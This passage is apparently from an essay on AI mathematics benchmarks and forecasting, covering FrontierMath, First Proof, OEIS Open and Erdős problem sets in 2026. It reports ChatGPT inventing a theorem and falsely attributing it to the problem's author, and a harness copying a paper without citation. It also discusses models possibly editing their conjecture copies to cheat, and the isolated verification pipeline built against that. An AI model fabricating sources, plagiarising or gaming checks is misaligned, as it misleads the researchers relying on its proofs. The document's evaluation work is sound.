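| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, both models did much better on the problems OpenAI had not seen, whereas cheating would have produced the opposite result. The held-out problems were probably easier by chance. On Tiers 1 to 3, scores were ten points higher on the problems OpenAI had seen, but Epoch AI found that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps was statistically significant.

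### What people expected of FrontierMath

Leading models scored below 2% on FrontierMath at its launch. Yang-Hui He recalls a feeling that the problems would be safe from AI for years, and that machines would not score above 5%. Terence Tao called the research-level problems extremely difficult and thought the hardest might stall AI for several years, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 量子位. Epoch AI suggested on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

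Later forecasters knew that scores were climbing but still underestimated how fast. The International AI Safety Report 2026 cites a Forecasting Research Institute panel whose median forecasts for FrontierMath scores were 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030. In mid-2026, Epoch AI measured Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Both scores exceeded the panel's 2030 forecast more than three years early.

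These are the main Tier 4 scores, with the number of private problems that each one represents:

| Date | Model | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | About 5% | 2 or 3 of 48 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 of 48 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | 15 of 48 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 of 48 |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | About 75% | 31 of 41 |
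| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 34 of 41 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 36 of 41 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 of 41 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 41 of 41 |

Epoch AI published the GPT-5 Pro score in *FrontierMath Tier 4* and the GPT-5.2 Pro score in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. OpenAI itself published GPT-6 Astra's score. LLM Reference's score-tracking page, *FrontierMath Tier 4*, ranks GPT-6.1 Sol first based on a run by Epoch AI.

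The number of problems changes in mid-2026 because many of the old ones were faulty. OpenAI had found more errors than it expected. Epoch AI then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems, and mathematicians rechecked them one by one. Version 2, released in June 2026, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the benchmark.

This is a serious problem for anyone who bet on a high score, since some prediction markets used thresholds of 85% or 90%. If the official answers to a fifth of the problems were wrong, a perfect mathematician would score about 80% and the market would resolve NO. Some errors only make a question unclear and don't have this effect, but a trader in 2025 could not know how high a score was possible. A market's outcome could depend more on whether it accepts version 2 than on how good the AI is.

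### Extending the curve

Barnett thought that extending past trends would have beaten his own judgement. The Tier 4 scores are a chance to try this. A score cannot rise above 100%, so forecasters often fit a logistic curve, which is shaped like a flattened S. It assumes that the ratio of solved to unsolved problems grows by the same factor every month. If s is the score and t is the number of months since July 2025, then

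ln(s/(1 − s)) = a + bt.

Take the first three scores in the table:

| t | Score | s/(1 − s) | ln(s/(1 − s)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.053 | −2.94 |
| 3 | 6/48 | 0.143 | −1.95 |
| 6 | 15/48 | 0.455 | −0.79 |

The line that best fits the last column has a = −2.97 and b = 0.36, so the ratio of solved to unsolved problems grows by a factor of e^0.36, or about 1.43, each month. For September 2026, t is 14 and the line gives −2.97 + 0.36 × 14 = 2.07. This converts to a score of 1/(1 + e^(−2.07)), or about 89%.

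A simpler forecaster might have drawn a straight line through the percentages themselves:

| Date | Logistic forecast | Straight-line forecast | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 48% | 38% | 38% |
| September 2026 | 89% | 64% | 97.6% |

In March the straight line looked perfect, while the logistic curve looked ten points too high. A forecaster who switched to the straight line on that evidence would have chosen the worse method and missed the September score by more than 30 points.

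The logistic forecast was still too low, and I would not put much weight on its success. Version 2 probably raised scores by removing faulty problems, so some of the increase after March was not AI progress. A curve that fits is also easy to pick in hindsight. But the curve reaches 75% on the hardest tier in June 2026, while the panel's median forecast was 2030.

Forecasters might also have used a logistic curve with a ceiling below 100%, but a ceiling estimated from current models can be too low for later ones. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* counted the problems that models had solved at least once in many attempts. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the benchmark 32 times, and these runs solved only one problem that no other run had solved. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison that could search the web, solved 14 that no other system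 had. The estimate of under 70% was a sensible ceiling for the models of the time, but Claude Fable 5 later scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3.

### Scores near 0% and 100%

Very low scores are a poor basis for forecasts because one lucky or unlucky answer can change the result substantially. The "about 5%" at the launch of Tier 4 could mean either two or three problems out of 48. In October 2025, the only two scores available were that one and GPT-5 Pro's six problems. A logistic curve fitted to them would have predicted a score of 70% for September 2026 if the first score was three problems, and 92% if it was two.

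Low scores also understate progress. On the logistic scale, going from 5% to 12.5% is as large an improvement as going from 50% to 73%. FrontierMath gives no partial credit, so a model may have learned most of the steps a problem needs and still score zero on it. The IMO does give partial credit, but Kontorovich observes that AI went from no points in 2023 to 28 in 2024, which suggests that even partial credit gives limited warning of a jump in scores.

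When scores are near the maximum, flaws in the test may cause the remaining errors. Even if every question is sound, a system that fails 7% of such problems would still get all 41 right about one time in 20, so a perfect score doesn't rule out a real weakness. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol differ by one problem, which is no evidence that one is better at mathematics. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that it can no longer separate good systems from better ones.

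People also use "solved" to mean either solved in a single run or solved at least once by any model. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 problems in one run, but models had solved 17 at least once. Epoch AI called this higher count "pass@the-kitchen-sink". It reached 100% in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra solved the last remaining problem, though Astra missed a different problem in the run that scored 97.6%. A forecast that "AI will solve all of Tier 4" is therefore ambiguous unless the forecaster specifies which count to use.

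### Do short problems with known answers matter?

Many mathematicians were unimpressed by the olympiad results. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* is by a mathematician who became a tenured professor despite failing to make the US team at school. Contest problems take hours, and somebody has already solved them. Contestants know that a short solution exists and that it uses only standard school mathematics. Researchers rarely know either, and may spend months on a question that turns out to be the wrong one.

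FrontierMath addresses only part of this objection. Its problems draw on many fields and can take specialists weeks, but the writers had to know the answer and put it in a form a program could check. This excludes most questions of the form "why is this true?" Jay Pantone, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, said that earlier AI systems always looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas GPT-6 Astra's solution was quite close to his own. That is encouraging, but a mathematician had to read the solution to find this out, because the score would have been the same if the model had used a numerical shortcut.

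I think Yang-Hui He goes too far in concluding from these scores that AI can solve a well-defined research problem in any branch of mathematics 90% of the time. The Tier 4 problem writers chose their problems because they had solved them within weeks. Epoch AI also tried GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems that nobody had solved, and the model solved two.

The scores worked well as an early warning, though. AI won olympiad silver in July 2024 and gold in July 2025, and solved nearly a third of Tier 4 by January 2026. That May, a model found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. Nobody could have predicted from the Tier 4 scores which conjecture AI would settle first, or when, but a mathematician who took them seriously in January had four months' notice that AI might soon settle a famous open question.

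## First Proof: lemmas from unpublished papers

A program can grade FrontierMath because every answer is a number or something similar, but mathematicians mostly produce proofs. First Proof, which eleven mathematicians started in early 2026, tests whether AI systems can write proofs. Its questions are lemmas, the intermediate results used to prove a larger theorem. Mathematicians contribute lemmas they have proved but not published, AI systems try to prove them, and specialists read the attempts.

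*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proofs have to be unpublished because AI systems search the literature so well that it is hard to tell whether they have solved a problem or found a published answer. Keeping the proof private helps, but the ideas behind it may already be public. Martin Hairer had posted a very short sketch of his proof on his homepage, and ChatGPT cited it as a detailed proof. Tammy Kolda received an AI solution to her problem that was better than her own, then found its main idea in an older paper.

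### Ten problems and one week

The team tested public models on roughly 20 questions and kept ten, each with a proof of about five pages or less. The ten questions came from nine fields, including algebraic topology, symplectic geometry, the study of random processes, and numerical linear algebra. In February 2026 the team published the questions with encrypted solutions, and it released the decryption key about a week later. Anyone could take part, and nobody formally graded the results.

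Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* gives the approximate outcome:

| Who ran the AI | Problems apparently solved | Human help |
|---|---|---|
| First Proof's team, using public models | 2 | None after the prompt |
| Outside groups, using networks of models | 1 more | Varied, and nobody checked |
| OpenAI, using an unreleased model | 5 | Some |
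| Google DeepMind, using its Aletheia agent | 6, with experts divided over one | None, according to Google |

*Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's staff helped the model. They suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, asked it to expand some proofs after experts had commented, and passed drafts between it and ChatGPT. For some problems, they chose the best of several attempts. The model was still in training that week. It solved problems 9 and 10 first, then problem 6, and problem 4 two days after that. OpenAI had thought its proof for problem 2 was probably right, but withdrew it after reading the official commentary.

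The two companies together solved as many as eight problems, compared with three for everyone using public models. They may have had better models, better software around the models, or more human help than they disclosed. First Proof has not been able to find out which, because it later admitted only systems built on public models. This rule kept Aletheia out of the second round, according to *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026). By October a public model could solve seven out of ten problems in a different set, so the companies' February results probably gave a fair idea of what public models would be able to do within the year.

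### The second round, with referees

In the second round, in June, the organisers ran every system themselves. Each system had 24 hours to solve ten new problems with no further human input. The human proofs of these problems were up to eight pages long. About 30 specialists graded the anonymised answers much as journal referees would, rating each one essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. The first two ratings counted as a pass. Nature described the round as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data, and formal grading by mathematicians.

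Three of the four entrants were harnesses, meaning software that calls a model many times and checks its work. These are their results, from the editorial decisions and costs that Abouzaid and colleagues published:

| System | Main model | Passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
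| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

At least one system passed on each of seven problems. Technical faults disrupted Momus's run, and ProofCouncil returned nothing for problem 6 because of repeated errors from OpenAI's servers. The organisers think ProofCouncil would otherwise have passed, since ChatGPT did. Even so, the two harnesses built on GPT-5.5 Pro cost 27 and 41 times as much as the model alone and gained at most two more passes.

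### One question and four answers

Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov contributed a question about dividing a total weight of 1 into pieces of any sizes and keeping each piece independently with probability p. The average weight kept is p. They asked for which values of p the chance of keeping a weight of at least p is at least p, however the weight is divided.

With a single piece, the chance is exactly p. Two equal pieces rule out every p between 1/2 and 1. At p = 0.6, for example, you have to keep both, and the chance is only 0.36. Three equal pieces rule out every p between 1/3 and 1/2. At p = 0.4, you need at least two of the three, and the chance is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352.

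If p = 1/k for a whole number k, the answer is yes. We can drop each piece into one of k boxes at random. The contents of any one box are then what we would get by keeping each piece with probability 1/k. The boxes hold a total weight of 1, so at least one of them must hold 1/k or more. Each box has the same chance of holding that much, so that chance must be at least 1/k.

That leaves most values below 1/3. Milojević and Sudakov had proved that the answer is yes for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by connecting the question to a conjecture about sums of numbers. They suspected that proving it for every p up to 1/3 might be as hard as proving that conjecture, which is almost 40 years old and only partly resolved.

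ProofCouncil ruled out the values above 1/3 other than 1/2 and 1, and proved the cases p = 1/k. It also proved the cases p = 2/k for k ≥ 6, which appear to be new. It missed the connection to the conjecture and left out some citations. All three referees judged the mathematics correct and recommended minor revisions, so its partial answer passed.

The UCLA harness and ChatGPT went further and argued that every p up to 1/3 works. Both relied on a comparison between uneven and even divisions of the weight that does not appear in the papers they cited for it. The referees found a counterexample to UCLA's version and noticed that a slightly weaker form of ChatGPT's version would imply a form of another open conjecture. They rejected both submissions, as well as Momus's, which proved the cases p = 1/k with a published argument that it did not credit, then wrongly claimed that no other values except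 0 work.

Marking only final answers might have reversed the ranking of these submissions. If the answer is yes for every p up to 1/3, as people suspect, UCLA and ChatGPT would have received full marks.

### The work of judging

AI errors are hard to find, partly because they differ from the ones a referee expects. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that some were mistakes no human who knew what the words meant would make. In one rejected proof about a random heat equation, ChatGPT cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere", and that difference was the main difficulty of the problem. For a geometry problem, ChatGPT invented a theorem equivalent to the one it had to prove, attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, and deduced the answer in a few lines.

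Aletheia produced two versions of its proof for problem 7 of the first round. According to *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), one is valid and the other has a well-hidden fatal error.

In June, 30 referees met for two days to review 39 submissions. That is about a day and a half of a specialist's time for each proof, not counting any work before or after the meeting. ChatGPT had produced its proofs for about $12 each. First Proof gives referees modest research funding, paid for partly by unrestricted donations from AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both entered systems. Referees do not know which system wrote which proof, and this offers some protection against bias.

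The referees' standard was also lower than a journal's in one respect, because a correct and comprehensible proof could receive no worse than minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. Three systems solved a problem about Möbius bands to the referees' standard by adapting a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. ProofCouncil followed the paper line by line in places, even using the same labels, without citing it. A journal would probably have rejected that submission immediately.

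An AI judge is much cheaper but provides weaker evidence. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that the Ansatz system passed all ten June problems. An AI verifier approved nine of the proofs, and the tenth was a partial answer to the question about weights. The human solutions had been public since June.

### Nine out of ten in October

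The third round allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages and gave separate marks for correctness, exposition and attribution. A wrong proof could score less than a blank answer, which scored zero. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five entrants.

ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine problems for $1,888, while GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36 (First Proof, 2026). Every problem had at least one correct solution. The entrants also included the academic harness MerLean and Anthropic's Siege, which left some problems unanswered. Humanize solved no problems and cost about $2,000. It was built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run.

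The write-ups improved less than the mathematics. Referees found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative marks for exposition.

### Somebody else chose the lemma

First Proof covers a real part of a mathematician's job. Its questions arose in research and were not written for automatic grading. A typical mathematician might create and solve a few like them in a year, and many are too small to publish alone. Abouzaid and colleagues point out that identifying such lemmas as the crucial steps in a larger work takes significant effort. The AI systems don't have to do this, because they are given lemmas that mathematicians have already identified.

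Sucharit Sarkar's June problem was whether a new kind of space, which he and two colleagues had defined, can always be shrunk to a point. They spent two or three hours trying to prove part of this, then looked for a counterexample and found one at once. All four AI systems found counterexamples too. Sarkar considered the definition to be the novel part, but the systems were given it in the question, so the problem didn't test whether they could come up with it.

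The selection of problems also affects the scores. The organisers asked for proofs that needed a nonstandard insight, and before the June round the contributors tried their problems on several public models, which solved none of the ten. This makes the set harder for AI than a random selection of lemmas, though the page limit probably makes it easier.

Difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for AI, at least in these June examples:

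| Problem | Time the contributors took | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Sarkar's new space | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| Symmetries of infinite structures | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| Maps between four-dimensional boxes | About two weeks, at a third of their working time | 0 of 4 |
| Random heat equation | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| Lattices built from trees | Four to five months, including work on a wider conjecture | 2 of 3 |

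王 reports that Lauren Williams, another organiser, thought the unsolved problems were further from the published literature in direction and method, but not necessarily harder. The contributors also had trouble predicting the results. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang gave a sufficiently advanced AI system a 40–50% chance of clearly and correctly verifying the last step of their problem, but none of the four passed.

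First Proof also has no human baseline. The contributors had solved every problem, so people score 100% by design, but nobody has given the same ten problems to other mathematicians for 24 hours. OpenAI guessed that a university department with the right specialists could conceivably solve many of the February problems in a week. A single mathematician would probably solve very few outside their own field. ProofCouncil's score of nine out of ten may therefore be far above what the median professional could achieve and still be little evidence of whether AI matches the best specialist on each problem.

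### How little ten problems pin down

Suppose the ten problems were a random sample of similar lemmas, and a system could solve a share q of all of them. Its score on ten would have a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/10). A rough 95% confidence interval includes every q that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score:

| Score | Plausible values of q |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| 5 of 10 | 24% to 76% |
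| 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |

Ten problems are enough to show that ProofCouncil is better than Humanize, but not that OpenAI's model improved between June and October, when its score rose from five to seven. If both versions could solve 60% of such problems, the later one would still solve at least two more than the earlier one about a quarter of the time. The intervals also account only for chance in which problems were drawn, not for how people chose them.

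First Proof would need about 96 problems, or nearly ten rounds, to measure a success rate near 50% to within ten percentage points. At one round every four months, this would take about three years, and the models would change many times in that time.

Williamson considers First Proof probably the most comprehensive picture available to research mathematicians, but says it has not been running long enough for meaningful extrapolation. He wrote this during the third round, whose results do little to change that. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the second and third rounds because the problems and scoring changed. The top score is now so close to the maximum of ten that the next round, in January 2027, can show little improvement by the best system unless the problems become harder.

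## Open conjectures attempted in bulk

A First Proof round has only ten problems, because mathematicians must solve each one beforehand and specialists must read every answer. Open conjectures don't have to be solved beforehand, and if they are written in Lean, a computer can check hundreds of attempted proofs. Epoch AI released two lists of such conjectures in August and September 2026, one of mostly obscure conjectures and one of well-known problems. AI companies were announcing solutions to some even more famous problems around the same time, but the lists are better for tracking progress.

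### Why the failures matter

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who catalogues Erdős's problems on a public website, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom didn't know about. Weil deleted the post.

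AI systems have since solved plenty of problems that really were open, but even these successes are hard to learn from. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FRONTIERMATH ERDŐS*, build on a lecture by Terence Tao to explain why. Companies announce successes but not failures, so ten solutions could come from 20 attempts or from 4,000. They often don't disclose what the attempts cost or how much mathematicians helped. They also rarely run different models on the same problems, so nobody can tell when the ability first appeared.

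When models attempt a fixed list of open conjectures, everyone knows how many problems they tried. Each model gets the same budget and no human help. Because the conjectures are open, no model can have memorized a proof.

This last protection is weaker than it sounds, because "open" only means that the person who keeps the list doesn't know of a solution. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that two AI enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, posted a proof of Erdős problem 333 on Christmas morning in 2025. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977. A month later, a team led by Google DeepMind reported running Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom listed as open. Gemini solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

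### The 492 conjectures of OEIS Open

Contributors to the OEIS often add conjectures to its entries. George Tsoukalas and colleagues at Google DeepMind started with 2,649 open ones and had Gemini choose 500 that seemed interesting, not famous, and suited to automatic proof. An AI agent then translated them into Lean. Eight were removed for technical reasons, leaving 492.

DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus keeps a population of proof sketches, which are Lean files with gaps. Gemini-based agents revise the sketches and can call AlphaProof to fill a gap. Other agents rank the sketches, and the higher-ranked ones get revised more often. The search ends when a sketch has no gaps and passes the checks. AlphaProof Nexus settled 44 of the 492 conjectures.

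Adamczewski turned the same conjectures into the benchmark OEIS Open and gave general-purpose models a much simpler set-up: a command line, a text editor, and a tool that shows how much time and money is left. He tested the newest models only on a random subset of 100, with a larger budget.

| System | Conjectures | Budget for each | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus | 492 | Up to about $50 on successes | 9% |
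| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 492 | $50 | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 492 | $50 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 492 | $50 | 30% (147) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | $200 | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | $200 | 43% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | $200 | 44% |

The simple set-up did better than AlphaProof Nexus partly because its models were newer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 came out two to three months after the version of Gemini that DeepMind used. But when Adamczewski gave models 476,000 mathematics papers to search, or let them delegate work to other agents, their scores didn't improve.

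A model with a command line might try to cheat, for instance by editing its copy of the conjecture. Adamczewski therefore splits each attempt across three isolated environments, none with internet access:

1. The model writes its proof in the first. Only the Lean source code leaves.
2. A clean copy of Lean compiles the code in the second.
3. In the third, a program called SafeVerify compares the result with a trusted copy of the conjecture, rejects any extra axioms, and runs every step through Lean's kernel again.

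Adamczewski also rechecked Claude Opus 4.8's answers with another program, Comparator. It rejected proofs of five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect and accepted two proofs that had been too large for SafeVerify. The total therefore fell from 147 to 144.

One of the conjectures, made by Zhi-Wei Sun in 2013, concerns the remainders when the numbers 2^k − k (1, 2, 5, 12, and so on) are divided by n. Sun conjectured that every possible remainder appears within fewer than 2(p − 1) terms, where p is the nth prime. For $56, a model proved this false at n = 550,172, where at least 17,135,927 terms are needed and Sun's limit is at most 17,135,926. Nobody would find this counterexample by hand, though it probably doesn't explain much about why the pattern holds for so long.

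Sun proposed 37% of the conjectures. For 47%, the OEIS entry has no links or references, so most of them have probably received little attention. A high score on OEIS Open is evidence that AI can produce original proofs cheaply, but only weak evidence that it can solve problems that mathematicians have spent years on.

### What ten times the money buys

Adamczewski recorded how much a model had spent when it settled each conjecture. The share settled rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending. If Claude Fable 5 settles 44% at $200 and continues along this line, its percentage at a budget of x dollars is

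s(x) = 44 + 10 log₁₀(x/200).

| Budget per conjecture | Share settled | Out of 492 |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 44% | 216 |
| $2,000 | 54% | 266 |
| $20,000 | 64% | 315 |

The first row is Adamczewski's own projection from the subset to the full list. The subset has only 100 conjectures, so the 44% has a standard error of about five percentage points, or about 24 conjectures out of 492. The other two rows also assume that the trend continues beyond $200, where there are no data.

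Additional solutions become expensive as the budget rises. With a limit of $200 per conjecture, about 276 would remain unsettled. Spending up to another $1,800 on each of these would settle about 50 more, but could cost nearly $500,000, or around $10,000 per additional solution. Claude Opus 4.8's successes cost an average of $10, excluding failed attempts. If all 345 failed attempts used their full $50, the total cost per success was about $127.

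The formula can't hold indefinitely. It reaches 100% at about $80 million per conjecture, but some conjectures may be impossible to settle from Lean's axioms at any price. Others may imply a famous unsolved problem. Proving such a link would often be as far as a mathematician could get for now, but OEIS Open doesn't count it. Models also have information about their budgets and may adjust their spending to fit, so a model with $2,000 might not behave like one with $200 that simply keeps going.

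Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were only a few points ahead of the previous generation. By the formula, doubling or tripling the budget would add about as much.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

When Adamczewski told OEIS contributors about the results, they quickly found formalization errors besides the mixed-up sequences that Antti Karttunen reported. In *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, D. S. McNeil described a conjecture that a certain sequence is defined for every positive n. The Lean version also included zero, and the AI disproved it by taking n = 0. Another AI, which wrote the plain-language summary, pointed out that zero isn't positive. McNeil suggested a separate category for cases like this. M. F. Hasler noted that "positive" includes zero in French, so even a careful translator could make the same mistake.

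A worse example is on Adamczewski's list of solved conjectures. Neil Sloane had conjectured that, after a shift, one sequence matches another taken from a figure in a paper. The Lean version defined the second sequence as a copy of the first, so the AI's proof, which cost $3, only showed that the sequence matches itself with a shift of zero.

Adamczewski recommends scepticism about any conjecture that a model settles for less than $5. The examples from McNeil and Karttunen cost about $1 or less. His paper lists the 100 most expensive of 153 solutions, and the cheapest one listed cost $3, so more than a third of the 153 fall below his limit.

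Many of these are probably fine. Another $3 proof establishes a real, though easy, theorem about perfect numbers, which equal the sum of their smaller divisors. If n is an even perfect number, sums of those divisors produce every whole number from 1 to n. For 6, the divisors 1, 2 and 3 give 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. DeepMind's team also had a person review all 44 of AlphaProof Nexus's solutions and found no misformalizations. Faulty statements should help every model about equally, so they distort absolute scores more than comparisons between models.

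### Bloom's 68 Erdős problems

Bloom had criticized the use of his website as an AI benchmark. Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved first were obscure and needed only easy modifications of known techniques. For FrontierMath Erdős, he picked 68 conjectures that he considered especially difficult and interesting. A human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom roughly estimates that AI had previously solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

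The selection is personal, as Bloom admits, and the problems aren't fully independent. Seven concern Sidon sets, in which every pair of numbers has a different sum, so one new idea might settle several. Three concern the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that points exactly 1 apart always have different colours, with one problem for each possible answer (5, 6 or 7). Proving any one would settle all three.

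Each model got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%). Four other models (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom had underestimated Astra's prices, so its attempts could run well past $300. Astra also disproved problem 1 in this run, but that attempt cost $405, and they didn't count it.

Problem 1 is to find how small the largest number in a set of positive whole numbers can be if different selections from the set must always have different sums. Powers of two such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. In the problem, which dates from 1931, Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Mathematicians had found sets that brought the fraction down to about 22%, and GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture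 by showing that it can be as small as you like.

With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once. The computing cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. The benchmark run itself cost roughly $10,000 per solution.

People and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, according to the latest count, in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That total includes Astra's five, and OpenAI's October release accounts for many of the others. Outsiders could choose which problems to work on and spend as much as they liked, so the total is not a score for any one model.

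The 17 solutions also make the benchmark harder to reuse, since later models may train on them. Epoch AI's remedy is to compare models only on problems that were open when the models' training data ended. That could eventually leave 51 problems, and Astra's official score on those is zero because both of its successes are among the 17. A later model that also scored zero on the 51 might therefore be as good as Astra or better.

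### Problems that a program can check

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes another list, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which had 50 problems at the end of July 2026. It doesn't use Lean. The AI has to construct something, such as a graph or a polynomial, and a program written for that problem checks whether it works. An editorial board of three mathematicians, including Bloom and Daniel Litt, reviewed the problems, which fall into four levels:

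| Level | What the problem or its solution is like |
|---|---|
| Moderately Interesting | At least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it |
| Solid Result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy if this were their typical output |
| Major Advance | The median person in a broad area, such as number theory, would learn at least the outline of the solution |
| Breakthrough | The median mathematician in any field would want to know, and it might be among the best results of the year |

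These levels measure importance more than difficulty, but they are useful because the board assigned them before anyone had a solution. Neither OEIS Open nor FrontierMath Erdős grades its problems individually.

The checking method doesn't work for most open questions in mathematics, because they ask for a proof that something is always true. It also can't confirm that the object a problem asks for doesn't exist. Epoch AI guesses that between 10% and 40% of the problems are unsolvable because the object doesn't exist or is too big to check, so even a perfect system wouldn't solve all of them.

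Epoch AI has also removed three problems from the list. Its *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits Barreto and Price with getting GPT-5.4 Pro to solve the first problem solved by AI, a hypergraph problem rated Moderately Interesting. Epoch AI removed that problem in July after deciding in hindsight that it wasn't notable enough, though notability is hard to judge fairly after a machine has succeeded. Epoch AI dropped the other two because their checking programs were unreliable.

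Deciding who solved a problem has been difficult too. In August a team of three people and Claude reported finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of +1s and −1s with 668 rows in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. A program can check this by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with the solution. The day before, it had credited people with solving another problem on the list, about equations whose symmetries form a group called M23. One of the solvers had said that it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's.

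Epoch AI added the label "human + AI" in September for problems that people probably couldn't have solved without AI, according to its *FrontierMath*. It suggests counting these as AI solutions when someone needs a yes-or-no answer. A prediction market on how many of the problems AI will solve could therefore resolve differently in August and September without any new mathematics, unless its creator had written a rule for collaborations.

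### The announced results, May to October 2026

On 20 May OpenAI announced a disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced evenly in a row give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2n. Erdős knew of arrangements that beat every fixed multiple of n, but he conjectured that the count never grows much faster than n, meaning that for any c > 0 it stays below n^(1+c) once n is large enough. OpenAI's model found arrangements that break this limit for some c, using algebraic number theory, a field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Mathematicians improved the result within weeks. Bloom and three colleagues then used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. Quanta Magazine called the May result the first historically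 significant proof by an AI model.

On 19 July Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerns maps that move every point to a new position given by polynomials. It says that another polynomial map can undo such a map if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume near each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere. A counterexample may be very hard to find but easy to check, by computing the determinant and showing that two different points land in the same place.

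*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (OpenAI, 2026), released on 1 August, reports results in geometry, coding theory, group theory and other fields from an early version of Astra. Bloom rated them above the unit distance result. OpenAI called the ten "a selection". Willison (2026) relays OpenAI's figure of less than $2,000 per result and points out that the company didn't say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

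The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

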